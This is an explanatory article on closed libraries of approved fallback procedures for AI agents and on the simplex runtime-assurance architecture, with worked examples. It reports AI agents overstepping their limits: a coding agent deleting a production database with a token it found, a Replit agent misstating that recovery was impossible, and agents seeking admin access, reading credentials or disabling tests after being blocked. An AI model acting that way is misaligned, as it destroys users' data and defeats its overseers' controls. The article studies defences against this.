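# Libraries of approved fallback procedures for AI agents

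## What a library of approved fallbacks is

A library of approved fallbacks is a set of alternative procedures, checked by people in advance, for an AI agent to use when one of its actions fails or a safeguard blocks it. An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal by taking actions, such as running commands, calling other software or steering a vehicle, and choosing each one based on what the last one did. Designers can restrict the agent to these procedures instead of letting it invent another way to the goal, so nobody has to trust a plan made up on the spot. However, the procedures will not fit every failure, and an agent that may not improvise has to give up when none of them fits. Engineers have given aircraft and driverless cars such sets of procedures, and researchers have recently started to build them for agents that run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

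### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, the company was using the coding agent built into Cursor, a code editor, for a routine job. The agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 and was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes before customers get them. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

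The agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning its login details were not the ones the service expected. Nobody had told it what to do in that case, and it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. It needed an API token, a string of characters that lets a program act on someone's account, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent Railway a single deletion request, and the deletion took nine seconds by Crane's count. The volume held the production database, the live database containing customers' bookings.

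It is fairly clear why a fix in staging reached production. The volume had the same name in both environments, Aquino (2026) reports in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* after an interview with Crane. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. That account is consistent with the shared name, but it is weak evidence of what produced the action, because a model's explanation after the event is just more generated text.

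The agent used a token that carried far more authority than its purpose required, though retellings describe it differently. Crane says he made the token to add and remove custom web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes it as a token with access to the whole account, the broadest type the company issues. Abdelwahab also explains that nobody could undo the deletion because the agent had called an older programming interface that deleted volumes at once, whereas someone who deleted a volume through Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to reverse it.

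The data came back in the end. Crane at first had only a three-month-old backup, because the deletion seemed to have taken the newer ones too, and he spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway turned out to have separate disaster backups off site. According to ABC News's Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, and Railway's chief executive said it took 30 minutes once his team was in touch with Crane. (Leib's wording suggests that the deletion happened on the Saturday. Crane's own post puts it on Friday afternoon, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also gives 24 April.)

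### What a closed library would have changed

The routine job in staging was the agent's primary plan, the course of action it was following before anything went wrong. Its response to the mismatch was an improvised recovery, a new way to the goal that nobody had vetted. Improvised recoveries are often fine, and agents are useful in large part because they get around small obstacles without bothering anyone. In this one, the agent relied on a guess about what a command would affect and used a key it happened to find.

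Suppose PocketOS had given the agent a fallback library instead. Each entry contains an approved fallback, which is a procedure that somebody has vetted, and the conditions under which the agent may use it. For a credential error in staging, one entry might fetch the current credential again from the company's password store, and another might undo the most recent change to the staging configuration. Operations teams already write procedures like these, called runbooks, which could be adapted into entries. A trigger determines when the agent should abandon its primary plan, and here it could be a few lines of code that check for authentication errors. A selector, which may be a person, a fixed rule or the model itself, then picks an entry. If no entry fits, the agent uses the last resort, which for a coding agent would normally be to stop and tell a person what is wrong.

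The library is closed if software prevents the agent from acting outside the entries once the trigger fires. A closed library would have blocked the agent's search through unrelated files for a token and its request to Railway. Crane would have received only a message about a staging password. Closing the library would have taken some work, though, because the agent could use its command line to send a request to any service on the internet. The engineers would have had to remove the command line when the trigger fired or filter every command that went through it.

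The library could still have let the deletion through. A trigger that relies on the agent to report its own failure does nothing if the agent treats the deletion as the next step of its job. A credential mismatch at least produces an error message that other software can catch, but many failures don't. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a study of how agents detect faults in their tools, recommends checking the values that tools return as well as the errors they raise, because the failures that agents miss don't appear on error dashboards either.

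Vetting can also go wrong. "Delete the staging volume and create it again" is a sensible procedure to approve, but with two volumes of the same name, an agent following it could have destroyed the production database, unless the procedure included a check on which environment the volume belonged to.

The selector can also overlook an entry that would have worked. In July 2025, an agent from Replit, another coding company, deleted data from the production database of a customer named Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then told him a rollback would not work, but that he recovered the data by hand. If a model is the selector, a mistake like that sends the agent to its last resort even though the library contains a usable procedure.

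### What narrower permissions alone would have changed

Most commentary on the case focused on the token, and the obvious remedy is to give the agent less authority. If the only token on the machine had been one for staging, Railway would have refused to delete a production volume. Railway's *Public API* documentation lists tokens for a whole account, for one workspace and for a single environment within a project, so Crane exaggerated a little in writing that every Railway token was effectively root, meaning that it could do anything. Abdelwahab concedes that the narrower tokens existed but that the screens for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

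But Crane had made the token to manage web domains, not for staging work, and the domains that customers visit normally belong to production. The narrowest ordinary token for that job would have been a production one, which can apparently still delete volumes. In *Project Token Can't Rename Volumes*, a Railway user, 0xsikipon, complained in September 2026 that single-environment tokens can create and delete volumes but cannot rename them. These tokens restrict a program to one environment but allow it to do most things there. To prevent the deletion, Railway would have had to offer a token that could only change domains, which is close to what Crane asked for afterwards. Of the documented access routes, only the one for third-party apps relies on permissions that the user approves one by one.

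Another problem with relying on permissions is that an agent still has to do something after a request is refused. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took bug-fixing tasks that a coding agent could solve and broke the working environment in one of twelve ways. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had to repair code in a folder it was not allowed to change. By the fifth step, it had been denied the edit, checked who owned the folder and been refused a change to the permissions, which was enough to establish that only a person with higher privileges could help. It then retried the edit, sought administrator access, and tried to read protected credentials and disable the failing test, until it ran out of steps with the folder still locked. An agent in that state will use any access the permissions don't block, which in PocketOS's case was a token in an unrelated file.

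Permissions limit the damage that any one action can do, including actions the agent takes when nothing is wrong and the fallback library does not apply. A closed library determines what happens after the refusal. Railway took a third approach and extended the 48-hour delay to every deletion, so an agent can still make the same mistake but its owner can undo the deletion.

### Why a list in the prompt is not a closed library

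In its explanation, the agent quoted one of PocketOS's rules, which was never to run destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user asks (git is the tool programmers use to track versions of their code). Crane says this matched both Cursor's published instructions to the model and his project's own rules. Read literally, the rule did not cover this case, because deleting a volume is not a git command. The agent applied it to volumes only afterwards, when Crane asked.

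A company could list the permitted fallback procedures in the model's instructions. The model would usually comply, but its output would also depend on the task, the error message and what it learned in training about finishing jobs, and nothing would block a command that broke the rules. Crane called this arrangement "advisory, not enforcing". When software enforces the library, a separate program compares each proposed action with the permitted ones and passes on only those that match, regardless of how the model interpreted its instructions.

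The distinction has not faded yet, even though better models follow instructions more reliably. In February 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 well aligned overall but recorded some increase in "overly agentic behavior" when it operated a computer. That June, Anthropic found that Mythos 5, a much stronger model, also sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 68 runs in which agents went ahead with an unprotected operation after a tool had correctly reported that the protection was missing. In a separate experiment, there were no such losses in 576 runs where software enforced the protection.

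Offering an agent a way out helps, even when nothing forces the agent to use it. Chen and colleagues ran eight models on their broken tasks with and without an extra tool that let the agent stop and file a ticket asking a person for help. This amounts to a library containing only a last resort, with no enforcement. On faults that needed outside help, the share of runs in which an agent made an unsafe request after seeing enough to know it was stuck fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. The share that ran until the step limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. Agents without the tool could already end a run honestly by submitting their work marked as unverified, so the gain seems to come from telling agents plainly that handing over is acceptable.

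The effect depended heavily on the model. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model, filed a ticket in only 19.7% of the runs that called for one. For that model, Chen and colleagues added what was effectively an outside trigger, a set of rules that detected telltale sequences of errors and then sent the agent a reminder to review its options. On a fresh set of tasks, the reminder raised the share of handovers from 16.3% to 42.5%. More than half of the blocked runs still had no handover because the agent could ignore the reminder, whereas in a closed library the same rules would have ended the attempt.

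Enforcement can also cause failures, because it makes a bad trigger binding. In ten of the runs with the ticket tool, an agent asked for help over a fault that would have cleared after two failed calls, and all ten runs ended without a repair. A closed library whose trigger fired that early would fail every such task. Enforcement software also has bugs. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which Cursor's planning mode, which is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything, failed to stop it from deleting files. A member of Cursor's team attributed this to a critical bug.

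### Coverage and capability cost

Whether a closed library is worth having depends on two quantities. Coverage is the share of failures that the library has a procedure for. Capability loss is the useful work that doesn't get done because the agent may not improvise. An example with invented numbers shows how the two combine.

An agent receives 1,000 tasks, and 200 of them are blocked. The library covers 120 of the blocked tasks (60%), and its procedures succeed on 108 of those (90%). The other 92 blocked tasks end in the last resort, 80 because no entry applied and 12 because the procedure failed. An agent free to improvise would finish 170 of the 200 but do serious harm in 10. Using the library therefore means finishing 62 fewer tasks but preventing 10 harms, which is worthwhile if preventing one harm is worth more than finishing 6.2 tasks (62 ÷ 10).

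This optimistically assumes that the library never causes harm. A selector can choose the wrong entry, or the right entry for the wrong volume. If wrongly chosen fallbacks cause 2 serious harms, the library prevents only 8 on net, and the threshold rises to 62 ÷ 8 = 7.75 tasks.

| | Improvising agent | Closed library, no harms | Closed library, 2 harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked tasks finished, of 200 | 170 | 108 | 108 |
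| Serious harms | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Library pays if one harm costs more than | – | 6.2 tasks | 7.75 tasks |

In general, let *B* be the number of blocked tasks, *r* the share of them that an improvising agent finishes, *c* the coverage and *s* the success rate of the library's procedures. Let *g* be the number of harms from improvising and *l* the number from the library. The threshold is then

*h* = *B*(*r* − *cs*) / (*g* − *l*).

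In the example, each extra percentage point of coverage lets the agent finish 1.8 more tasks. At 80% coverage, an agent limited to the library finishes 144 tasks, 26 fewer than an improvising agent. If the library causes 2 harms, the threshold is then 3.25 tasks per harm. At about 94% coverage, the two agents finish the same number of tasks. The difference in harms can matter more than the difference in finished tasks. If improvising caused only 3 harms and the library still caused 2, one harm would have to be as bad as losing 62 tasks to justify the restriction at the original coverage. If improvising caused no more harm than the library, it would be the better choice however bad each harm was.

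The example's invented 85% success rate for improvising is probably too high. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, agents that lost a capability partway through finished 39.9% of their tasks, against 63.3% when nothing went wrong, so they kept about 63% of their normal performance. With 63% in place of 85%, the improvising agent in the example finishes 126 tasks, the capability cost falls to 18, and the threshold with 2 library harms falls to 2.25. The 5% harm rate is harder to check because it depends on what counts as serious. Chen and colleagues found a similar rate, 3.89%, but they included requests that the system refused. When Ma and colleagues deliberately broke a protective service, agents dropped the protection in 41 of 249 runs, but most dropped protections would not end in disaster.

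Some of the 62 tasks can also be recovered, because the last resort passes them to a person. In the experiment with the reminders, Chen and colleagues cleared the fault whenever the agent asked for help and then let the agent continue, and completed repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. How much work is recovered depends on the handover. Nearly all the tickets in their main experiment described the problem and the help needed, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of what the agent had already done, so whoever picks up one of those tasks has to work out the rest.

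The last term in the formula, the severity of a harm, varies the most. Because of the PocketOS deletion, Crane lost a weekend and his customers were without three months of reservations on a Saturday morning. That was surely worse than having to repair a staging password eight times. If the 48-hour delay had already applied to the agent's request, Crane could have undone the deletion when the first customers texted him. The harm might then have been an hour's outage, and a closed library that guarded against nothing worse could well have done PocketOS more harm than good.

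## The simplex architecture in control engineering

In the worked example above, 80 of the 200 blocked tasks went straight to the last resort because the library had no entry for them. Control engineers, who write the software that steers machines, have an older way to avoid such gaps, which is to override the main program while the machine is still in a state that the fallback can handle. Checking a system while it runs and overriding it before it breaks a safety condition is called runtime assurance. A well-known form is the simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed in the 1990s.

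### Safe upgrades for factories

Simplex began as a way to replace software in factories and defence systems without stopping them. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe a plant whose researchers had found a way to raise yield and quality and shown that it worked on a pilot line. The line manager would not install it because the technician who wrote the control programs had left the company, and the last attempt to modify them had brought the whole process down.

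The standard protection at the time was to run the same program on several computers and use the majority output. This helps when a computer breaks, but not when the program has a bug, because every copy has the same one. It also hinders upgrades. If engineers put a new version on one computer of three, the other two outvote it however good it is. If they put it on two and it has a bug, the system fails. Sha and his co-authors instead let two controllers issue different commands as long as both met the same requirements. They compared this to the oxygen masks in an airliner, which work differently from the pressurised cabin but also keep the passengers alive. Where a subsystem could do damage by failing, they put a trusted "safety unit" between the new software and everything else, so that no command could bypass it.

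Sha and colleagues demonstrated the idea with a personal computer that balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless the controller keeps correcting it. Audience members could rewrite the control program while it ran and insert any bugs they wanted. Sha and colleagues report that the audience could improve the control but not degrade it. A second prototype, with three computers, kept control even when someone with full administrator rights attacked one of them. They don't report how many bugs people tried, so the demonstration has limited value as a measurement.

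### Sorting with an unverified program

Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, published in *IEEE Software* in 2001, questioned the common belief that software becomes more robust when several teams write different versions of it. It proposed keeping one simple version as a backup for the complex one. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha's later restatement, explains the idea with a program that has to sort a list.

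Bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order, is slow but simple enough to prove correct. A faster program may be too complicated to verify. Sha's system runs the fast program first but lets it access the list only through a small verified object, which can move items but cannot add, delete or change them. When the fast program finishes, verified code reads through the list once to check that it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program exceeds its time limit, the system uses bubble sort instead. The restriction is as necessary as the check, because without it a faulty program could overwrite every item with a zero and the list would still pass.

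For a million items, a good fast sort makes roughly 20 million comparisons and the check makes 999,999, so checking adds about 5%. Bubble sort may need 500 billion comparisons, but the user waits for it only when the fast program fails. A University of Illinois lecture presents the example as an exam. A student named Joe gets an A for a fast, correct program, a B for a slow, correct one and an F for an incorrect one, and he has a 50% chance of getting the fast sort right. If he adds the check and uses bubble sort as a fallback, he gets a B in the cases where the fast sort alone would have earned an F.

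Sorting is an unusually easy case because a program can check the whole answer before anyone uses it. A controller has to issue a stream of commands, and often nobody can tell whether a particular steering command is the right one. Sha therefore has the system check only whether the machine, after carrying out the command, would still be within the range that the simple controller can stabilise. The system rejects any command that might take the machine outside that range and allows all others, including bad commands from which the machine can recover.

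### The Boeing 777's two control laws

Sha's practical example is the flight control software of the Boeing 777. It contains two control laws, which are rules for turning the pilot's inputs and the sensor readings into movements of the aircraft's control surfaces. The normal law, which Boeing wrote specially for the 777, is complex and optimises handling over a wide range of conditions. The secondary law derives from the one Boeing developed for the 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. According to Sha, when the normal law is in use, the 777 should always fly within the envelope that the secondary law can stabilise.

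Sha trusts the secondary law because of its long service rather than a proof like the one for the bubble sort. He counts it as simple because engineers understand it well and it probably has few undiscovered errors. Operators could come to trust a fallback procedure in the same way, by following it hundreds of times. A service record is limited, however, because it covers only the conditions that came up, and in the 777's case it also came from a different aircraft.

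### The three parts and the switching rule

Later papers use standard names for the parts. The advanced controller does the job and can be anything, including a neural network or a person. The baseline controller is the one that engineers trust to keep the machine safe. The decision module is a small trusted program that uses the machine's state and the proposed command to determine which controller's command goes through. For a software agent, the advanced controller would correspond to whatever follows the primary plan, the baseline controller to an approved fallback, and the decision module to the trigger. The fallback library in this architecture has only one entry, so it needs no selector to choose between procedures.

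The decision module has to look ahead, because a machine can be doomed before anything has gone wrong. A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out. They distinguish the states that break no safety condition now from the smaller set in which a controller can keep it that way. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define that smaller set for a given baseline controller. Let *U* be the set of unsafe states, β(*s*) the command that the baseline controller gives in state *s*, and *f*(*s*, *a*) the state that follows when the machine carries out command *a* in state *s*. The recoverable set *R* is the largest set of states that meets two conditions:

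- no state in *R* is in *U*;
- if *s* is in *R*, then *f*(*s*, β(*s*)) is also in *R*.

The first condition means that *R* contains no unsafe states, and the second means that the baseline controller can keep the machine in *R* forever. When the advanced controller proposes *a* in state *s*, the decision module therefore switches to the baseline controller if *f*(*s*, *a*) is outside *R*. If the next state is uncertain, the module switches if any possible next state is outside *R*. As long as the machine starts in *R*, every step then ends in *R*, whichever controller gave the command.

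Phan and colleagues list several ways to apply the rule. The decision module can simulate the machine for one time step or, where the outcome is uncertain, compute every state the machine could reach in that step. Engineers can also work out a smaller region in advance, with a margin so wide that no single command can cross it, and have the module hand over control whenever the machine leaves that region. This takes almost no computing while the machine runs, but it interrupts some harmless commands.

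### A cart approaching a wall

Suppose a cart is moving towards a wall at 10 m/s. Its baseline controller applies the brakes, which slow it by 5 m/s every second. A cart with speed *v* and deceleration *b* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*b*) to stop, so this one needs 10 m. The cart is in the recoverable set if the wall is at least 10 m away.

The decision module checks the cart every 0.1 seconds. Between checks, the advanced controller could accelerate at up to 2 m/s². In that case, the cart would cover 1.01 m before the next check and reach 10.2 m/s, from which it needs 10.40 m to stop. The module must therefore hand over if the wall is closer than 11.41 m. In general, with acceleration *a* and a checking interval *t*, the handover distance is

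*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*).

If the advanced controller proposed coasting instead of accelerating, the distance would be 11.0 m, so a module that checks the actual command can wait slightly longer than one that always assumes the worst-case command.

Now suppose the engineers can certify the brakes at only 3 m/s², perhaps because they have not tested them on a wet floor.

| | Certified at 5 m/s² | Certified at 3 m/s² |
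|---|---|---|
| Distance covered before the next check | 1.01 m | 1.01 m |
| Braking distance from 10.2 m/s | 10.40 m | 17.34 m |
| Handover distance | 11.41 m | 18.35 m |

The advanced controller now controls about 7 m less of the track, although neither it nor the brakes have changed. It could instead keep control until the wall was 11.4 m away by approaching at no more than about 7.8 m/s.

Within the recoverable set, simplex's one fallback applies to every failure, provided that the engineers' model of the machine is right. This coverage reduces capability, because a weak fallback has a small recoverable set and the decision module has to interrupt the advanced controller more often. An ordinary library does not interrupt the agent until something fails, but it may then have no procedure that applies.

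A well-designed switching rule need not be very cautious. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) describes how to automatically derive switching conditions that require little computation. In simulations of a microgrid, a small local electricity network, the design took control from a neural network only a short time before a violation would have become unavoidable. It also kept the microgrid safe when attackers tampered with the neural controller's inputs.

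### Handing control back

In the original architecture, the decision module disabled the advanced controller after a bad command until a person switched it back on. This was safe, but the cart would stand at the wall until somebody came. In the Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues, the advanced controller is a neural network and can regain control.

If control returned as soon as the reason for taking it away was gone, the two controllers would keep swapping, so the condition for returning it has to be stricter. For a simulated rover that had to reach a target among obstacles, the decision module switched to the baseline controller if, at full speed, the next step would leave an obstacle closer than 0.41 m. That allowed 0.2 m for braking, 0.2 m as a safety distance and 0.01 m for the blind spots between sensors. The module returned control to the network only when the nearest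 obstacle was at least 0.81 m away. The baseline controller braked, picked a safe direction at random, turned and drove that way until the network could resume or the rover had to brake again.

While the baseline controller drove the rover, the network kept proposing commands, which were used only for retraining. A simulator predicted the result of each command, and the training algorithm heavily penalized those that led to unrecoverable states. Phan and colleagues ran the rover from 10,000 random starting positions, and the decision module took over in 456 of the runs. They then tested the network without the decision module from 1,000 starting positions. The original network would have triggered a handover in 100 runs and reached the target in 865. After about 71,000 rounds of retraining, those figures were 8 and 970. Three million further samples of ordinary training gave a smaller improvement,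 probably because retraining concentrated on situations where the network had triggered handovers. However, the obstacles stayed in the same positions throughout training and testing, so some of the gain may be specific to that course. The rover also still needs its decision module, because retraining did not eliminate handovers.

Their other main test was an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. An overdose can push blood sugar dangerously low, and because insulin can't be removed once delivered, the baseline controller can only turn the pump off. Phan and colleagues deliberately gave the network too little initial training. In simulation, 250 of the first 400 runs led to a handover, and none of the remaining 9,600 did. The recoverable set in this test protects only against low blood sugar. If the pump stayed off, the patient's blood sugar would eventually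 rise too high, which the guarantee does not cover.

An experiment with an inverted pendulum showed that a safety mechanism can also prevent learning. In one training method, the system replaced each unrecoverable command with the baseline controller's command and trained the network on the replacement. In the other, it trained the network on its own bad command, with a penalty. Networks trained on replacements produced an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while networks trained with penalties produced none. A network that trains only on corrected commands gets no signal that its own were bad. The same could presumably happen to a software agent if its developers trained it with a fallback library that silently replaced its actions.

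### Checking the fallback while the machine runs

Proving that a baseline controller is safe can be harder than writing it, and for complicated machines there may be no standard method for building one that is proven safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for this proof by having the decision module check the baseline controller's plans at runtime.

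At each step, the advanced controller proposes one command. The baseline controller builds a plan that starts with that command and then takes the machine to safety. The decision module simulates the whole plan. If the plan is safe, the module stores it and sends the advanced controller's command. If the plan is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the module discards it and sends the next command from the last plan it stored. A plan counts as safe only if the machine can repeat its final command indefinitely without harm, as a parked car can by staying parked.

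The proof is that the system starts with a safe plan and the decision module only replaces it with another safe plan, so the system always has one to follow. The machine stays safe even if both controllers are wrong. But the proof would also hold for a decision module that rejected every new plan, and the machine would then never do its job. Mehmood and colleagues therefore add a second theorem. The advanced controller's commands always go through if they are all recoverable, the baseline controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan.

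Researchers tested Black-Box Simplex in simulation. In one experiment, twelve robots on a circle had to swap sides without coming within 1.7 units of each other. The decision module rejected ten proposals, all the robots arrived, and the closest pair came within 1.724 units. In another, groups of F-16 aircraft flew towards the centre of a circle. The baseline controller used neural networks that imitated a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which had mostly been analysed with two aircraft at a time. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass 175 feet apart, where anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. Black-Box Simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With fifteen aircraft, the minimum separation was 1,500.5 feet, and the aircraft flew in a roundabout-like pattern that had not been programmed.

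Black-Box Simplex also kept the aircraft closer to the advanced controller's direct routes than the networks alone did. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but turned them much further off course than necessary, and the closest approach was 5,342 feet. Under Black-Box Simplex, it was 1,600 feet.

Computing time limits this approach. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, and the system chose new commands every two seconds. In that time, a single laptop simulating fifteen aircraft one after another could simulate only about seven seconds ahead (2 × 55 ÷ 15 ≈ 7.3), probably too little to get them safely past each other. The aircraft would remain safe on their stored plan but would follow it more often, which would hinder the mission. A faster program or more computers should fix this. A bigger difference from a library of approved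 fallbacks is that people vet the decision module instead of the individual plans. The module then approves each plan just before the machine may need it.

### What the guarantee assumes

Simplex guarantees safety only under four assumptions:

- the model of the machine is correct;
- the sensors report the state correctly;
- the switch happens in time;
- the fallback is safe from every state in which the decision module may invoke it.

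In the cart example, a small violation of one assumption is enough to lose the guarantee. If the advanced controller accelerates until the last permitted moment, the baseline controller takes over at 10.2 m/s, 10.4 m from the wall. The cart then stops right at the wall if all four assumptions hold. The table shows what happens when one of them fails.

| What goes wrong | Speed at which the cart hits the wall |
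|---|---|
| The brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5 | 4.6 m/s |
| The distance sensor reads 1 m too far | 3.2 m/s |
| The switch comes 0.1 seconds late | 3.8 m/s |

Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model. The usual remedy is to include the uncertainty in the model and prove safety for the worst case. Certifying the cart's brakes at 3 m/s² does this, so the extra 7 m of handover distance can also be attributed to uncertainty about the brakes.

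Sensors are a weak point in much of this research. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers have access to the full state of the system, and concede that reconstructing it from partial readings is error-prone. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes a laboratory at the University of Illinois where computer-controlled cars sometimes collided and the camera system that tracked them could misjudge their positions. Crenshaw rebuilt the camera system on the simplex model, after which it reported the cars' positions correctly at least 99% of the time. It also gave a confidence estimate, so that other software could stop a car whose position was in doubt. The estimate was probably the more important change, because at ten readings a second an error rate of 1% still means a wrong position every ten seconds.

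If engineers can bound the sensor error, the decision module can allow for it. Mehmood and colleagues simulated seven robots with uncertain positions and speeds, and the module took about 1.5 milliseconds to compute everywhere the robots might go. Checking less often has a larger effect. If the decision module checked the cart every half second instead of every tenth of a second, the handover distance would rise from 11.4 m to 17.35 m, nearly as much as with the weaker brakes.

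Whether a fallback is safe depends on the machine and its surroundings. Braking is reasonable for a cart unless another cart is close behind. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so its fallback might be to circle, or to level its wings and pull up, as the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system does. A spacecraft can move into an orbit that keeps it clear of its neighbours.

Sha also requires that faults in the complex part of the software be unable to corrupt the simple part or the code that switches between them. The 1995 safety unit had this protection because the new software could communicate only through it.

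### Language-model agents that use software tools

Simplex places no requirements on the advanced controller. One of Sha's examples is a hospital pump that lets patients give themselves morphine. Nobody can verify the patient, but the pump has to be safe whichever button the patient presses and however often. Several proposals from 2026 give a language model the patient's role as the unverified controller.

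The most direct proposals concern physical machines. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a research agenda for vehicles and drones that use large pretrained models. A verified safe controller and a monitor would sit beneath the models, and components that interpret sensor data would have to report "unknown" when the data did not support a conclusion. *GURU* (2026), a design for agents in engineering and operations, applies the pattern at several levels. Learned agents act as the advanced controller, validated solvers or collision-avoidance algorithms as the baseline, and a rules engine as the decision module. Both designs need a trusted program that can take over. Such programs exist for keeping aircraft apart, but nobody has a verified program for repairing arbitrary software. A coding agent's baseline controller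 would therefore do much less than the agent, typically undoing the last change and stopping.

*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes the transfer of simplex to language-model agents as an open question, because their failures come from faulty probabilistic reasoning and ignored protocols instead of broken hardware or explicit errors in logic. This difference in causes seems to be the smaller part of the problem, because a decision module only has to predict what a command will do, regardless of why the advanced controller went wrong. That prediction is often the harder part when the agent uses software tools.

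In the PocketOS case, Railway's records must have shown which environment each volume belonged to, so a decision module that looked up the volume could have predicted that the request would delete production data. The effects of a long script that calls a dozen services, or of an email to a customer, are much harder to predict. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, note that a related technique, which corrects a learning agent's actions, requires known rules for how the environment responds, and that the environments of language-model agents don't provide them. Unlike a cart, however, a software system can often be copied, and an engineer can run the command on the copy first. This gives a nearly perfect model of any effects that stay inside the copy, but it doesn't show effects outside it.

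Software can report its own state exactly, but the report may be out of date or incomplete. *ADF-EA* (2026), a system for agents that operate household and laboratory devices, deals with cases where a state changes after the agent verifies it but before the next action begins. Agents can also cause this problem for each other. In an example from *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026), two agents share a budget of $100,000, but each sees only its own part of the system. If each has a $60,000 purchase to make, both purchases look affordable, so separate decision modules for the two agents would approve both and exceed the budget by $20,000. Checking each purchase against the shared total at the moment it goes through prevents this. Databases do this routinely, but it works only if every purchase passes through the same check.

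Timing is mostly easier for software agents. A cart keeps moving while the decision module works, whereas a deletion request can wait a minute, or overnight, with no harm beyond the delay. But a cart approaches the wall gradually, while a software agent can go from normal operation to disaster in a single request. In 1995, Sha and colleagues defined the safety margin of a system that changes in discrete steps as the smallest number of hazardous states it must pass through before damage occurs. A medicine bottle is in one such state when its child-proof cap is pushed down. Railway's older interface deleted volumes immediately, so its margin was zero. The 48-hour delay adds a state in which the deletion is pending and the owner can still cancel it.

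A fallback can also be unsafe in less obvious ways. Stopping is usually harmless for a software agent, but an agent that stops halfway through moving customer records can leave both databases incomplete. Undoing the work can be worse, because later, finished work may depend on the step that was undone, as when an agent rolls back a flight booking but keeps the hotel it booked to match. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that fail partway through a task and restart from a saved checkpoint. The DART system restores only to points that keep the finished work consistent, and blocks the recovery if there are none. It recovered every test case in which finished work was at stake and simpler local recovery failed, and an audit across five domains found no unsafe rollbacks.

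The states from which DART can restore a task resemble a recoverable set, but DART looks for them after the failure, when the agent may already have left the set. A full simplex design would check before every action whether a safe way back would remain. It could allow a payment or an email only if nobody would ever need to reverse it or if a person approved it, so an agent that sends a lot of email would need frequent approvals.

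There is also no agreed set *U* of unsafe states for an office assistant or a coding agent. Some limits are easy to state, such as a spending cap or a ban on deleting production data, and a small program can serve as the decision module for those. A second language model could judge vaguer harms, but its judgments can be wrong. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) discusses a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange blocks. When GPT-4 also judged the plans, it accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones. A conventional program that checks each move against the rules would have accepted none. Today's models would do far better at blocks, but Samani and Atkeson also warn that models with shared training data can make similar errors, so a judge may miss exactly the mistakes that the agent makes. Identical copies of a program have the same problem,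 which simplex was meant to solve.

Bensalem and colleagues accept that guarantees for such agents will be probabilistic and propose three layers of checks. The first compares the plan with the user's instructions and the applicable policies, the second checks whether engineers have certified the current situation, and the third monitors execution. In their example, a care robot has to visit three rooms, and the second layer blocks one because of a medical procedure. If the situation as a whole fell outside the certified range, that layer would restrict the plan or call a person. If the layers work with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, all three work with probability at least *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2. If each probability is 99%, this minimum is 97%, so up to 30 tasks in 1,000 could still go wrong. The layers' probabilities would also be difficult to establish, because the steps of an agent's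 run depend on each other and engineers would have to measure again after every change of model. Bensalem and colleagues also concede that a layer could satisfy its safety guarantee by blocking everything, as in the Black-Box Simplex proof.

Where no verified check exists, Samani and Atkeson point to a robot planner called KnowNo. Its language model scores the possible next actions, and the planner keeps those above a threshold calibrated on instructions with known answers. If only one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the user. The user chooses how often the list of remaining actions should include the right one. At 95%, the list may omit the right action for up to one instruction in twenty, provided that new instructions resemble those used for calibration.

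## Automatic ground collision avoidance in the F-16

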